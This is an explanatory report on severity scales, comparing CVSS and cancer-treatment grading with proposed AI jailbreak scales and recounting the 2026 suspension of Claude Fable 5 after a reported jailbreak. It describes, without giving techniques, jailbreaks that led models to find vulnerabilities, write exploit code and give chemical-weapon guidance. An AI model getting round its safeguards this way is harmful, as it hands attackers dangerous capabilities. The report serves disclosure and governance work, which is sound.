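The researchers focused on attack vector, user interaction and scope, which experienced evaluators had said caused arguments. They measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and about 0 if answers vary as much as random picks.

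| Flaw | Metric | Most common answer | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious image opened in the Chrome browser | Attack vector | Network, about 70% | 0.33 |
| Malicious PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat | Attack vector | Local, about 60% | 0.21 |
| Banking app that does not verify the server's identity | Attack vector | Network, about 60% | 0.75 |
| Harmful code hidden in a link that the victim must click | User interaction | Required, 76% | 0.25 |
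| Harmful code stored on a page that the victim visits | User interaction | Required, 58% | 0.02 |
| Five of the flaws, each scored separately | Scope | Unchanged, about 60% | 0.04 to 0.08 |

The banking app's coefficient of 0.75 is misleadingly high. Opinion was about as divided as in the other two attack-vector cases, but most of the minority chose "adjacent network", which is next to "network" on the scale, so the disagreement counted as small in the coefficient.

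The results for scope are the most worrying. One participant wrote that asking ten people about scope gets you "10 coin tosses". About 60% of participants chose "unchanged" for every flaw. According to FIRST's official examples, that answer is wrong for the two of the five flaws that involve harmful code on web pages, so a majority vote would have got both wrong.

These disagreements can change the final rating. For the Acrobat flaw, about 40% of participants chose the less common answer on attack vector, and about 40% did so on scope. With the other six answers at their official values, the formula gives these scores:

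| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| Local attack | 7.8 (high) | 8.6 (high) |
| Network attack | 8.8 (high) | 9.6 (critical) |

Participants also scored two weaknesses that cause no damage by themselves, such as a server that reveals which software version it runs. Under FIRST's rules, a flaw that does no damage has a severity of "none", but fewer than 10% of participants gave either weakness that rating. The formula makes such weaknesses hard to score sensibly, because the score is 5.3 if the evaluator counts the version number as a small leak of secret data and 0 if not. One participant admitted to arbitrarily choosing "physical" as the attack vector to force a low score.

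Nine months later, 59 participants rescored two of their original flaws, mixed with two they had not seen. The severity rating changed for 68% of them. That figure appears to count anyone who changed at least one of their two ratings, because only 51 of the 118 ratings (43%) changed. Of those, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the evaluators had not become stricter or more lenient as a group, and most of the change looks like noise.

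Years of experience with CVSS had no measurable effect on scoring accuracy, and neither did FIRST's training courses, though few participants had taken one. Participants who consulted the official documentation while scoring were more accurate by about 0.4 standard deviations, but only about a quarter did so, and about 30% had never read it. All the personal factors together explained about 12% of the variation in accuracy. Wunder and colleagues conclude that the problem is mainly with the metrics and their documentation.

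The study probably overstates the inconsistency of published scores. The researchers chose disputed metrics and gave participants short descriptions. Participants also scored alone, though more than half said that coworkers always or often review their scores. But the researchers left out the metrics that depend most on context, such as the amount of data exposed, and there is no obvious reason to expect better agreement on those. Most participants knew that scores vary with the scorer, and about three quarters still found CVSS useful.

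Version 4.0 addresses two of the disputed metrics. It replaces scope with separate ratings for damage to the flawed system and damage to other systems. It also divides required user interaction into "passive", such as visiting a page that contains stored harmful code, and "active", meaning deliberate steps such as opening a file in a particular way. These changes are sensible because they turn a disputed borderline case into a documented example. Repeating the survey with version 4.0 would show whether the changes improved agreement.

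### Differences between scoring organizations

Organizations also score the same flaw differently. A newly discovered flaw gets an identifier, and often a CVSS score, from one of many authorized bodies, such as a software vendor, a security researcher or a national response team. NVD's analysts may then publish their own score. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) finds that vendors and response teams often score flaws higher than NVD does, while researchers tend to score them lower.

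This is surprising, since a vendor has a reason to play down flaws in its own product. Vendors may know more about what an attacker could do. AI vendors may not behave the same way, because software vendors know that other people will score the same flaw in public.

Disagreements were most often over attack complexity, user interaction and impact. User interaction was also one of the problem metrics in Wunder and colleagues' survey. The paper attributes part of the disagreement to descriptions that lack detail. Agreement has improved since 2025, possibly because descriptions have become more detailed.

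### Treating ordered categories as quantities

The answers to the eight questions are ordered categories, but the formula adds and multiplies them as if they were measurements. The definitions of "network" and "adjacent network" don't imply their assigned values of 0.85 and 0.62. The formula also adds ease of attack to damage, which a commentary on dotat.at likens to adding miles to minutes. The version for a changed scope includes a term raised to the 15th power, without explanation in the specification.

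The formula is better understood as a curve fitted to expert opinion. For version 3, the maintainers used the eight metrics to describe a set of real flaws, then sorted the flaws into severity levels. They hired mathematicians to find an equation that would put each flaw in its assigned level. No equation did so perfectly, and according to the specification, the formula can be off by up to 0.5 points.

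To check the result, Mell and colleagues took the 66 combinations of answers that cover 90% of the flaws in NVD. Twelve of CVSS's own experts compared these combinations in pairs, and the researchers used a voting procedure to merge their judgments into one ranking. They then found the scores closest to CVSS's that were fully consistent with the ranking. These differed from the actual CVSS scores by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. Only one of the 66 combinations was in the wrong band, with a CVSS score of 6.8 (medium) where the experts' ranking implied 7.2 (high).

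The report concedes that "such math is invalid in most cases" but defends the formula as a black box for ranking flaws. The defense is somewhat more credible because Jonathan Spring, one of the report's two lead authors, had earlier criticized the formula as unjustified. It holds only if people use the scores to rank flaws and do not average them.

The test also began with the eight answers already filled in. It shows that the formula turns answers into scores roughly as the maintainers would, but Wunder and colleagues' survey found that people often disagree about the answers. Because the test used the maintainers' opinion as its standard, it can't show whether flaws with higher scores do more damage.

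FIRST dropped the scoring formula in version 4.0 of CVSS. Experts compared 270 groups of similar combinations of metric values and ranked them. They also decided where in the ranking each severity band should begin, keeping the bands compatible with version 3. A lookup table gives each group a score, with small adjustments for combinations within the group. This is close to ordering a reference set first and then choosing the cut-offs.

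CERT/CC, a security center at Carnegie Mellon, designed an alternative that uses qualitative inputs and produces a decision about what to do instead of a number. That suits an organization choosing which flaws to fix first, but it would be less useful for comparing vendors because the right decision depends on who is making it.

### Grades for the side effects of cancer treatment

Doctors in cancer trials grade harm to patients with the National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025). An adverse event is any unfavorable sign, symptom or disease that occurs around the time of a treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. Grade 1 is mild, 2 moderate, 3 severe, 4 life-threatening and 5 death. The criteria then define these grades separately for each kind of event. An earlier version had more than 700 events, according to *Application of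 a Bayesian graded response model to characterize areas of disagreement*. Two examples show how different the definitions can be:

| Grade | General meaning | Anemia | Lymph node pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild or no symptoms, no treatment needed | Hemoglobin below normal but at least 10 g/dL | Mild pain |
| 2 | Minor treatment needed, or trouble with tasks such as shopping | Hemoglobin from 8 to 10 g/dL | Moderate pain, or trouble with such tasks |
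| 3 | Hospital care needed, or trouble with washing, dressing or eating | Hemoglobin below 8 g/dL, or transfusion needed | Severe pain, or trouble with self-care |
| 4 | Life-threatening, urgent treatment needed | Life-threatening, urgent treatment needed | Not used |
| 5 | Death | Death | Not used |

The general meanings make grades roughly comparable across events, while the AI Incident Tracker's levels are not meant to be comparable in that way. They also allow an event to use only some of the grades. Lymph node pain, for example, stops at grade 3, and cardiac arrest starts at grade 4. An AI vendor could likewise leave out levels that make no sense for a category, so that the worst spam would not automatically get the same level as the worst weapons advice.

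Anemia is close to ideal for consistent grading because a laboratory measures hemoglobin. Software often assigns grades for laboratory results automatically (Dennis and Fawcett, 2026, *CTCAE v6.0*). Grading anemia still takes some judgment because doctors can differ about who needs a transfusion. A patient with a hemoglobin of 8.5 meets the number for grade 2, but if the patient needs a transfusion, they also meet the treatment criterion for grade 3.

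There is no laboratory test for pain, fatigue or anxiety. *Evaluating the use of the EORTC patient-reported outcome measures*, the protocol for a trial covering 17 kinds of adverse event, says that no gold standard exists for rating them. The trial therefore measures whether clinicians agree with each other, and whether they agree more after seeing a questionnaire the patient has filled in.

### Where clinicians and patients disagree

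*Exploring differences in symptomatic adverse events assessment between nurses and physicians* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared how four nurses and three physicians at a Chinese hospital graded the same patients' symptoms. Detecting adverse events was a larger problem than grading them. The nurses detected significantly more events than the physicians, while the two groups' grades differed significantly only for fatigue. The similar grades are weak evidence that the groups agreed on individual patients, because two groups can assign each grade equally often while giving it to different patients.

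Other studies compare clinicians' grades with patients' own reports. *The Japanese version of the National Cancer Institute's patient-reported outcomes version* looks at patients whose clinicians had recorded no adverse event for a symptom. The share who also reported no severity for that symptom varied widely:

| Symptom | Patients who also reported none |
|---|---|
| Vomiting | 90% |
| Nausea | 79% |
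| Swelling in the arms or legs | 72% |
| Sadness | 53% |
| Pain | 48% |
| Anxiety | 39% |

More than half of the patients whom clinicians had recorded as pain-free reported pain. Agreement was generally better for symptoms that a clinician can see, but nausea doesn't fit this pattern well, since it is about as hard to see as pain. Symptom frequency probably explains part of the difference too, because if few patients vomit, clinicians who record no vomiting will usually be right.

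*Health-Related Quality of Life during Chemoradiation in Locally Advanced Rectal Cancer* shows a similar range of correlation between clinicians' grades and patients' reports. The correlation was highest for diarrhea, at 0.58, and very poor for insomnia. Even for diarrhea, some patients whom clinicians graded 0 reported quite high levels.

Patients are not perfectly consistent either. In the Japanese study, they answered the same questions on two consecutive days, and the average test-retest coefficient was 0.63, where 1 means perfect consistency. Symptoms can change overnight, so not all of the inconsistency is error. The only coefficient below 0.4 was for vomiting severity, on which patients and clinicians had agreed most. If few patients vomited, that would explain both results, just as rare harm can give AI raters high percent agreement and a low kappa.

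A shared scale immediately gave each field a common vocabulary. A security team knows what "critical" refers to, and a doctor can look up what grade 3 anemia means. Agreement on how to apply the terms came more slowly and depended on the criterion. Raters agreed well when an instrument measured the result and poorly when they had to infer someone else's experience. Even observable criteria can cause disagreement. CVSS evaluators can see whether a victim has to visit a web page, yet they split 58 to 42 over whether a visit counts as user interaction. An AI scale would therefore need observable criteria and explicit rulings on borderline cases.

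### Public cases and outcomes that can be checked

Researchers could find these problems in CVSS because the scores are public. Each known flaw has one identifier that everyone uses, and NVD publishes a description and a score beside it. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the answers behind it, in a short code called a vector string. Two people who score Heartbleed differently can see which of the eight answers they disagree about. An auditor could also spot an implausible "physical" attack vector on a flaw that anyone on the internet can exploit.

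AI vendors have nothing comparable for harmful outputs. They have no shared identifiers for outputs and keep most rated outputs internal, and a rating of "medium" alone doesn't show the judgments behind it. Vendors could publish those judgments with little effort, but publishing the outputs is harder because some are private or dangerous. NVD entries usually describe a flaw without including a working attack. Vendors could similarly publish a short description of a harmful output, though experience with CVSS suggests that leaving out too much detail would cause disagreement.

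Physicians who serve as investigators in US drug trials must also document adverse events and their grades, according to the National Cancer Institute's *CTCAE and Adverse Event Reporting*. An AI vendor that reports only the outputs it chooses to grade has no such obligation.

Both fields can also check some ratings against what happens later. A doctor who calls an event mild may see the patient in hospital the next week, and a security team can find out whether criminals are exploiting a flaw. CVSS has a separate metric for known attacks, so this evidence can change a flaw's overall score without changing its base score. AI vendors seldom learn what a user did with an answer. For some harms they could test the output instead, for example by running code on an isolated computer to see whether it works as an attack. For harassment or bad advice to someone in distress, the only comparable evidence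 would come from the people affected, and the cancer studies suggest that outside raters would often miss what those people report.

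## The jailbreak severity scales of 2026

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to withdraw its newest model because of a single reported jailbreak. Anthropic insisted the jailbreak was minor. The two sides had no shared scale for judging how severe it was, and by the end of the month several AI companies were drafting one.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

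On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program.

Two days later, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. In Amazon's tests, Fable had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one.

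On Friday, June 12, the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, an Anthropic source told Axios. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

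David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's account the next day. He said that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak, that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware quotes Sacks as saying the administration then acted "reluctantly". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated and was "overly confident". According to a Semafor report that Nolan cites, officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with it.

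Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), by contrast, says that the government had supplied only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. It says the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with the report's contents.

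Anthropic later tested this argument. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, found the same flaws, and that all eight models the company tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration. This is fairly good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report added little to what attackers already had, although it comes from the company whose product was off the market. It is weaker evidence about what else the same technique might have unlocked.

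On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

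The two sides may have been judging different things. Anthropic judged the outputs the jailbreak produced. At least some officials seem to have judged the model behind the safeguards, since one told Axios that other companies' models posed no comparable threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. A small gap in a very capable model's safeguards could look minor to Anthropic and alarming to those officials, even if they agreed on every fact in Amazon's report.

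### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale within days of Fable's return. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on it on July 3. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners are helping to develop it. A scorer rates each jailbreak on four axes, which Anthropic defines as follows:

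- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, such as vulnerability scanners and other public AI models. The top score is 4, for output at expert level, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Unreliable output lowers the score because the attacker still needs the expertise to pick out what works.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
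- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to get from knowing the technique to running an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can score 0.

The scorer adds the four scores and converts the sum into one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

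If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise the sum sets the minimum level, and a scorer may choose a higher one, for instance because the jailbreak has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software or because no fix is likely soon. It is less clear whether a scorer can raise a finding that got a zero for capability gain. That could matter for a jailbreak that is harmless alone but dangerous when combined with another, since Anthropic lists such combinations among the reasons to raise a level.

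The scale would probably not have ended the dispute over Fable. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would have scored zero or close to it for capability gain, and a zero would have made it CJS-0. Officials who thought the technique could reach the model's most dangerous abilities would have given it a 3 or a 4. But the disagreement would have been narrower and easier to test, because someone could have tried the technique on tasks that no other public model can do.

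Anthropic also used the capability-gain argument to defend itself in June, so a skeptic could say that the company wrote its side of the dispute into the scale. That criticism deserves limited weight because Amazon, which reported the jailbreak, is one of the partners drafting the scale, and an outside proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, also considers whether the unlocked capabilities are already available elsewhere.

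### What happens when other tools improve

Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j, became public in December 2021. Anthropic uses it to show how the scale applies to the same model behavior at different times.

A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have received a serious rating because the attacker would have gained a great deal. A jailbreak that got a model to do the same thing today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero. Log4Shell's CVSS base score, by contrast, would not fall merely because scanners had learned to detect it.

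This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond. A company has little reason to wake its engineers at night over a jailbreak that gives attackers only what they can get from a free scanner. But it makes CJS levels a poor measure of how a vendor's safeguards change over time. Suppose outsiders find 20 jailbreaks of a vendor's models in one year and 20 in the next, and both sets unlock the same capabilities. In the first year, no public tool offers those capabilities, so all 20 findings are rated high. If public tools offer what 15 of the jailbreaks unlock by the second year, only 5 findings are rated high. A customer might wrongly conclude that the vendor's safeguards had improved a lot.

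Small gains can also add up without any single rating showing it. Suppose four companies release models in turn, each slightly better at finding vulnerabilities than the last, and attackers jailbreak each one soon after release. If scorers count the earlier jailbroken models as "existing tools", every new jailbreak gets a low score for capability gain, even though the fourth might give attackers far more capability than they had before the first release.

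A finding's severity score depends partly on whether jailbroken models count as existing tools. In June, Anthropic compared Fable with what other public models could do without a bypass. A vendor that also counted what attackers can get from other companies' jailbroken models would have a higher baseline and so score its own findings lower.

Vendors could also score the same output differently if they compare it against different tools. A vendor that tests eight rival models before scoring capability gain might give the output a 0, while one that checks only the standard scanners might give it a 3. The comparison models also need the same amount of help, because a flaw is easier to find once someone has said which file it is in. Even if all vendors followed one procedure, a company that released a capable model with no safeguards would lower the severity scores of everyone else's jailbreaks.

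The companies knew about this difficulty before the Fable dispute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, described a "baselining challenge" in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). The report called it an open question that might benefit from common practices across the industry. In a February 2026 report on cyber risk, the Forum added that capabilities considered advanced today may become commonplace defensive practice.

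A partial solution is to publish the baseline with each rating: the date, the tools and models the scorer used for comparison, and whether those models had their safeguards on. Vendors could also re-score a fixed set of old findings every year. If the ratings of those findings fell from high to low, readers would know that a similar fall among new findings came at least partly from better tools elsewhere. Ideally, one organization would maintain a single baseline for all vendors so that readers could compare their ratings.

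### Can adding four scores produce exponential steps?

Ordered scores generally can't be added like measurements, but there is a case in which the CJS sum would work as Anthropic intends. Suppose the risk from a jailbreak is the product of four quantities: the damage an attacker can do with one use, the number of tasks it works on, the share of attackers with enough skill to use it, and the share who can obtain it. Let $g$, $b$, $w$ and $d$ be the scores for capability gain, breadth, weaponization and discoverability. If every step on every axis multiplies its quantity by the same factor $r$, then

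$$\text{risk} = R_0 \, r^{\,g+b+w+d},$$

where $R_0$ is a constant. Adding the scores is then equivalent to multiplying the quantities, and equal steps in the sum are equal multiples of risk. The rule about zero capability gain fits this picture too, since an attacker who gains nothing adds no risk whatever the other three quantities are.

The weak point is the assumption that every one-point step multiplies the risk by the same factor, $r$. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4, every four points of the summed score make one level, and each level is five times as serious as the one below. Then $r^4 = 5$, so $r$ is about 1.5. Raising capability gain from 1 to 4 would multiply the risk by only $5^{3/4}$, or about 3.3. That seems far too little for the difference between slight help to a novice and a major boost to experts.

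The choice of factor can also change which of two jailbreaks is worse. In this example, P is a well-known trick that mostly helps novices, and Q is a confidential technique that greatly speeds up experts:

| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Q | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 9 |

If every step multiplies the risk by about 1.5, P is 3.3 times as serious as Q. If each step of capability gain instead multiplies it by 10, and the other steps still multiply it by about 1.5, Q is about 90 times as serious as P. No evidence supports either set of factors. A scorer could use discretion to raise Q's level, but if scorers had to do this often, the scale would depend more on their judgment than on the sum.

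P rates higher than Q only because of ease of weaponization and discoverability. These axes mostly describe how likely an attack is and how soon it might come, so a CJS level, like a CVSS score, combines severity with likelihood. As a result, a technique is rated lower if the researcher keeps it confidential and higher if they publish it, even though the model hasn't changed. This is reasonable if the level is meant to guide how fast to respond, but the level would be a bad basis for credit or payment because it would reward researchers for being careless.

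The phrase "several times more serious" is also too vague for adding up findings from different levels. If each level is three times as serious as the one below, one CJS-4 finding is as serious as 27 CJS-1 findings, and if each is ten times as serious, it equals 1,000. A vendor with one critical jailbreak could look better or worse than a competitor with 100 low ones, depending on which figure a reader assumes. Publishing the number of findings at each level would avoid this problem, as it does for content scales.

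The maintainers could test the weights by asking experts to rank combinations of scores, as FIRST did for version 4.0 of CVSS. If most experts put Q above P, the maintainers would need to change the weights or replace the sum with a lookup table.

### The CNAS proposal and the Frontier Model Forum's framework

While Fable was still unavailable, CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposed a different set of four axes. CAISI and the National Security Agency would handle the assessment, so developers would not grade jailbreaks of their own models. The two proposals overlap a good deal:

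| What the scorer asks | CJS draft | CNAS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the unlocked capability? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does the technique work on? | Breadth, within cyber misuse | Universality, up to several domains |
| How many people could obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much skill does an attack take? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
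| Does it work for one reply, a conversation or a long autonomous task? | No separate axis | Depth |

Depth is a sensible addition because a jailbreak that keeps working through hours of autonomous work could do much more damage than one that produces a single reply. CNAS gives no rule for combining its axes, which avoids adding unlike steps but leaves officials to decide how severe a mixed result is. Its process partly deals with the baseline, because the agencies would reproduce each jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry, so all findings would be compared in a similar way.

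In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own framework. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a CVSS-style rating system. The headline lists capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to the draft's first three axes. Discoverability isn't in the headline, but that is too little evidence to conclude that the Forum dropped it.

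The clearest difference is who backs the framework. OpenAI belongs to the Forum but was not among the partners that Anthropic named for the CJS draft. A scale that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all used would remove one obvious source of incomparable ratings, but it would still belong to the companies whose models it is used to rate.

### Companies grading their own failures

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who have reported jailbreaks themselves, argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers grade reports by rubrics that differ between companies and that researchers often can't see. A finding that one developer rates as top severity "might barely raise an eyebrow with another". Developers also have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, says that even developers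 who listen to its reports contest the severity and set their own schedules for fixes.

Some reports apparently get no grade. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a jailbreak that had produced detailed guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from any programs they have for reporting security flaws.

The CJS draft answers part of this criticism. Its criteria are public, so a researcher can calculate a level and dispute the company's. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the draft for that reason. The ban on lowering a level also limits one way of playing down a finding, but it doesn't prevent low scores on the axes themselves. A company that wants a mild rating can give a zero for capability gain, which ends the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert.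 Senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often that happened.

Researchers also have an interest in how their findings are rated, because a critical finding gets them more attention than a low one and, in a paid program, perhaps more money. Rivals might also welcome a severe rating for a competitor's product. These motives are a reason to be wary of simply accepting the reporter's rating, but they don't justify letting companies grade themselves.

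Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* makes a similar point about ownership and suggests moving the scale to an established security organization, preferably OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance and is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The article's author is a founding member of that project and admits to being biased. Other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, so the move would reduce the companies' influence without removing it.

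Resilient Cyber also objects that the four axes leave out where a model is running. The same jailbreak is a much bigger problem in a model that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. A developer can't know how every customer uses its model, so it makes sense to publish a general level and let customers adjust it. But in Resilient Cyber's experience with CVSS, most organizations never make such adjustments. A warning beside the level, such as "treat as one level higher if the model can act without approval", might help a little.

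### Harms outside cybersecurity

The CJS draft covers only cyber misuse, and the classifiers that accompany it exclude fraud and scams without a technical component. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to agree on scales for other catastrophic risks too. They point out that Anthropic lets anyone report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, while its program for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks requires participants to be accepted and to sign a broad agreement. They think outside pressure explains this difference better than the severity of the risks does.

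Extending the scale beyond cybersecurity would take more than new examples. Breadth is a useful guide to severity in cybersecurity because an attacker can repeat a technique that works on many targets. With biological weapons, a jailbreak that produces only one complete recipe could be catastrophic but would score very low for breadth. Scorers would have to use their discretion to raise the level in the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

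Capability gain causes a different problem for harms such as harassment and encouragement of self-harm. Anyone can write a cruel message without an AI model, and people can find suicide methods elsewhere. Such outputs would score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0, even though Microsoft's content scale puts detailed suicide instructions near the top. The damage comes from a vulnerable person reading the text, and it is no smaller when the same words are available on another website. A common scale for all harmful outputs therefore can't use capability gain as a gate, though a separate scale for dangerous capabilities can.

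### No published test of agreement

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of whether independent scorers give the same jailbreak the same CJS level. Anthropic reports no such test with the draft and asks for criticism. *Redeploying Fable 5* concedes that any method of scoring jailbreaks will be imperfect.

The dispute over Fable is discouraging, but it is one case, and both sides had a lot at stake. The CVSS studies are a better guide, and they suggest that trained people will often disagree on borderline questions. The CJS draft has several of these. Scorers have to decide whether two attacks are distinct, how much skill a prompt takes, and how likely someone else is to find the technique. The hardest judgment may be whether a small capability gain is a 0 or a 1. If the other three scores are at their maximum, that one point can move a finding from the bottom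 of the scale to near the top.

A first test would be inexpensive and could use short written descriptions, as Wunder and colleagues' CVSS survey did, instead of the jailbreak prompts. Scorers from several vendors, CAISI and outside research groups would independently rate each description on all four axes. Half of them could receive a fixed list of comparison tools, while the other half chose their own. If the first half agreed much better on capability gain, the maintainers would know that differences in the baseline were causing much of the disagreement.

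## What a third-party audit of severity ratings would need

Agreement between scorers can show that a severity scale is usable, but not that a vendor applies it correctly to its own outputs. To check that, a third-party auditor (a body the vendor does not control) would have to re-rate outputs the vendor has already rated. Brundage et al. (2026) write that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. Nobody outside the company can currently check a claim such as "2% of our outputs are high severity."

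### The audit step by step

The audit should start from a precise claim, for example that 2% of a chatbot's replies between July and September were "high" under version 3 of the vendor's rubric. It then has five steps:

| Step | Access the auditor needs | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the rubric | Every version used in the period, with dates; for an LLM judge, also its instructions, exact model and cut-offs | Trade secrecy, and the risk of helping people evade the filter |
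| Draw a random sample | A list of all rated outputs with their dates, categories and levels | Secrecy about how much customers use the product; outputs the vendor has promised not to store |
| Grade the sample blind | The sampled text and whatever context the vendor's rating system saw | User privacy; dangerous or illegal material |
| Compare the ratings | The vendor's levels, which the sampling team has kept from the graders | Very little by this stage |
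| Report agreement by level and harm category | The right to publish without the vendor's approval | The vendor's wish to edit or delay; examples that could identify users |

The auditor needs the version history because a fall in the share of "high" outputs can come from new definitions alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in companies' published policies on catastrophic risk. Some commitments had become weaker, and without change logs outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from backsliding. A vendor has a fair reason not to publish its LLM judge's full instructions, but it could show them to the auditor in confidence and publish the level definitions and the dates of changes.

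The auditor has to choose the sample, because a vendor could leave out embarrassing cases. The list of outputs the auditor samples from could still be incomplete. One way to check is to send a few hundred requests through ordinary accounts during the audited period and see whether all the replies appear on the list.

Privacy is the hardest of these obstacles. Users have not agreed to let strangers read their chats, and conversations about self-harm or abuse are among the most sensitive. The auditor can limit the intrusion by working from the list, opening only the sampled outputs and reading them on the vendor's premises. Software can also remove names, but this can change the severity level under a scheme like Scale AI's, where a named target makes a finding more severe. Replacing a bank's name with "a named bank" would preserve the fact that the output named a target. If the vendor keeps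 no outputs for some customers, the auditor can't sample that traffic and should state how much is missing.

Trade secrecy is easier to handle. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a 2025 agreement under which the Forum's members share information about jailbreaks and other risks. The agreement restricts how recipients may use the information, and the Forum built legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property. However, those recipients are other developers with secrets of their own. An auditor has to publish something, so its contract should state in advance which results the vendor can't keep confidential.

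Graders should train on practice cases with known levels, then rate outputs with the same context the vendor's rating system had. The auditor should mix in duplicates to measure consistency. It should also mix in outputs whose level a panel has already settled, to measure how often graders miss severe harm or see it where there is none. When graders and the vendor disagree, a panel should settle the case without knowing who chose which level. The vendor could argue its side in writing, as long as the auditor reports the figures from before and after that argument.

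*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to allow time to fix findings before publication. This delay is reasonable when a finding would help attackers, such as a phrase that reliably gets past a filter, but much less reasonable when the finding is that 30% of "high" labels are wrong, which attackers can't use.

### Why grader error matters more than sample size

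Suppose the auditor wants to check the 2% claim to within half a percentage point, at 95% confidence. With $p = 0.02$ and a margin of $e = 0.005$, the required sample is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}{0.005^2} \approx 3{,}000.$$

This calculation assumes that graders make no mistakes. Suppose instead that they catch 80% of the outputs that really are "high" and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. If the vendor's claim is exactly right, a typical sample of 3,000 would look like this:

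| | Really high | Not high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders flag it as high | 48 | 29 | 77 |
| Graders don't flag it | 12 | 2,911 | 2,923 |
| Total | 60 | 2,940 | 3,000 |

The graders are right about nearly 99% of the outputs, but they flag 2.6% as "high", and 38% of those flags are wrong. This happens because 98% of the outputs are not "high", so even a 1% error rate produces many false flags.

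A larger sample makes this worse in one respect. With 3,000 outputs, the 95% interval runs from about 2.0% to 3.1%, so the vendor's correct figure is at the edge. With 30,000 outputs, the interval narrows to about 2.4% to 2.8%, which excludes the vendor's figure, and the auditor would confidently accuse an honest vendor of understating harm.

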